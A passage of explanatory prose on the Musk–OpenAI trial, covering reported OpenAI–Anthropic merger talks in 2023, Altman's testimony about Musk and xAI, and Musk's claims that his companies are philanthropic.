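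The trial also confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger during Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, Axios reported. The companies did not merge, but the talks count against a purely structural explanation of the race. Two leading rivals considered joining forces despite the competition between them, and they did so while Altman was gone.

Musk's published correspondence contains little evidence about why he founded xAI, because most of it is several years older than the company. His opponents attribute the founding to hostility toward OpenAI. "Mr. Musk did try to kill it," Altman said of OpenAI in testimony reported in OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), citing the founding of xAI and xAI's attempts to poach OpenAI's staff. Musk argues that his companies in general are inherently philanthropic because their technologies will "extend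 the light of consciousness", according to Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too* (2026). Someone who believes that would see no conflict between a mission and a for-profit company, but the belief is hard to reconcile with Musk's testimony that AI is safe only if people trying to make money are kept away from it.
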